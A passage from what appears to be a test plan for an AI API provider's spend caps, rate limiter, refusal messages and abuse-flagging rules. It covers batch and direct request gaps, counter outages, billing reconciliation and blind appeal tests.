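- **Gaps between entry points.** Set the account's spend cap to $1, spend 60 cents on direct requests and submit a batch worth another 60 cents. The batch should stop when the total reaches $1. Repeat with another key and another workspace.
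- **Failure of the central count.** Disconnect it for five minutes. Each gateway should admit about 60 requests per minute, and all of that usage should appear in the account's total afterwards.
- **Accuracy of the messages.** Trigger each kind of refusal, wait exactly as long as the response advises, and try again. If the retry fails on an otherwise idle account, the advice is wrong.

The company should also compare the limiter's totals with its billing records every night and investigate any difference above 0.5%.

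To test the suspicion rules, staff can run accounts that imitate an overnight agent, a product launch and a safety evaluation, and see which ones the rules flag. They should then appeal through the public form, without telling the reviewers it is a test, and record how long the answer takes and whether it is right.
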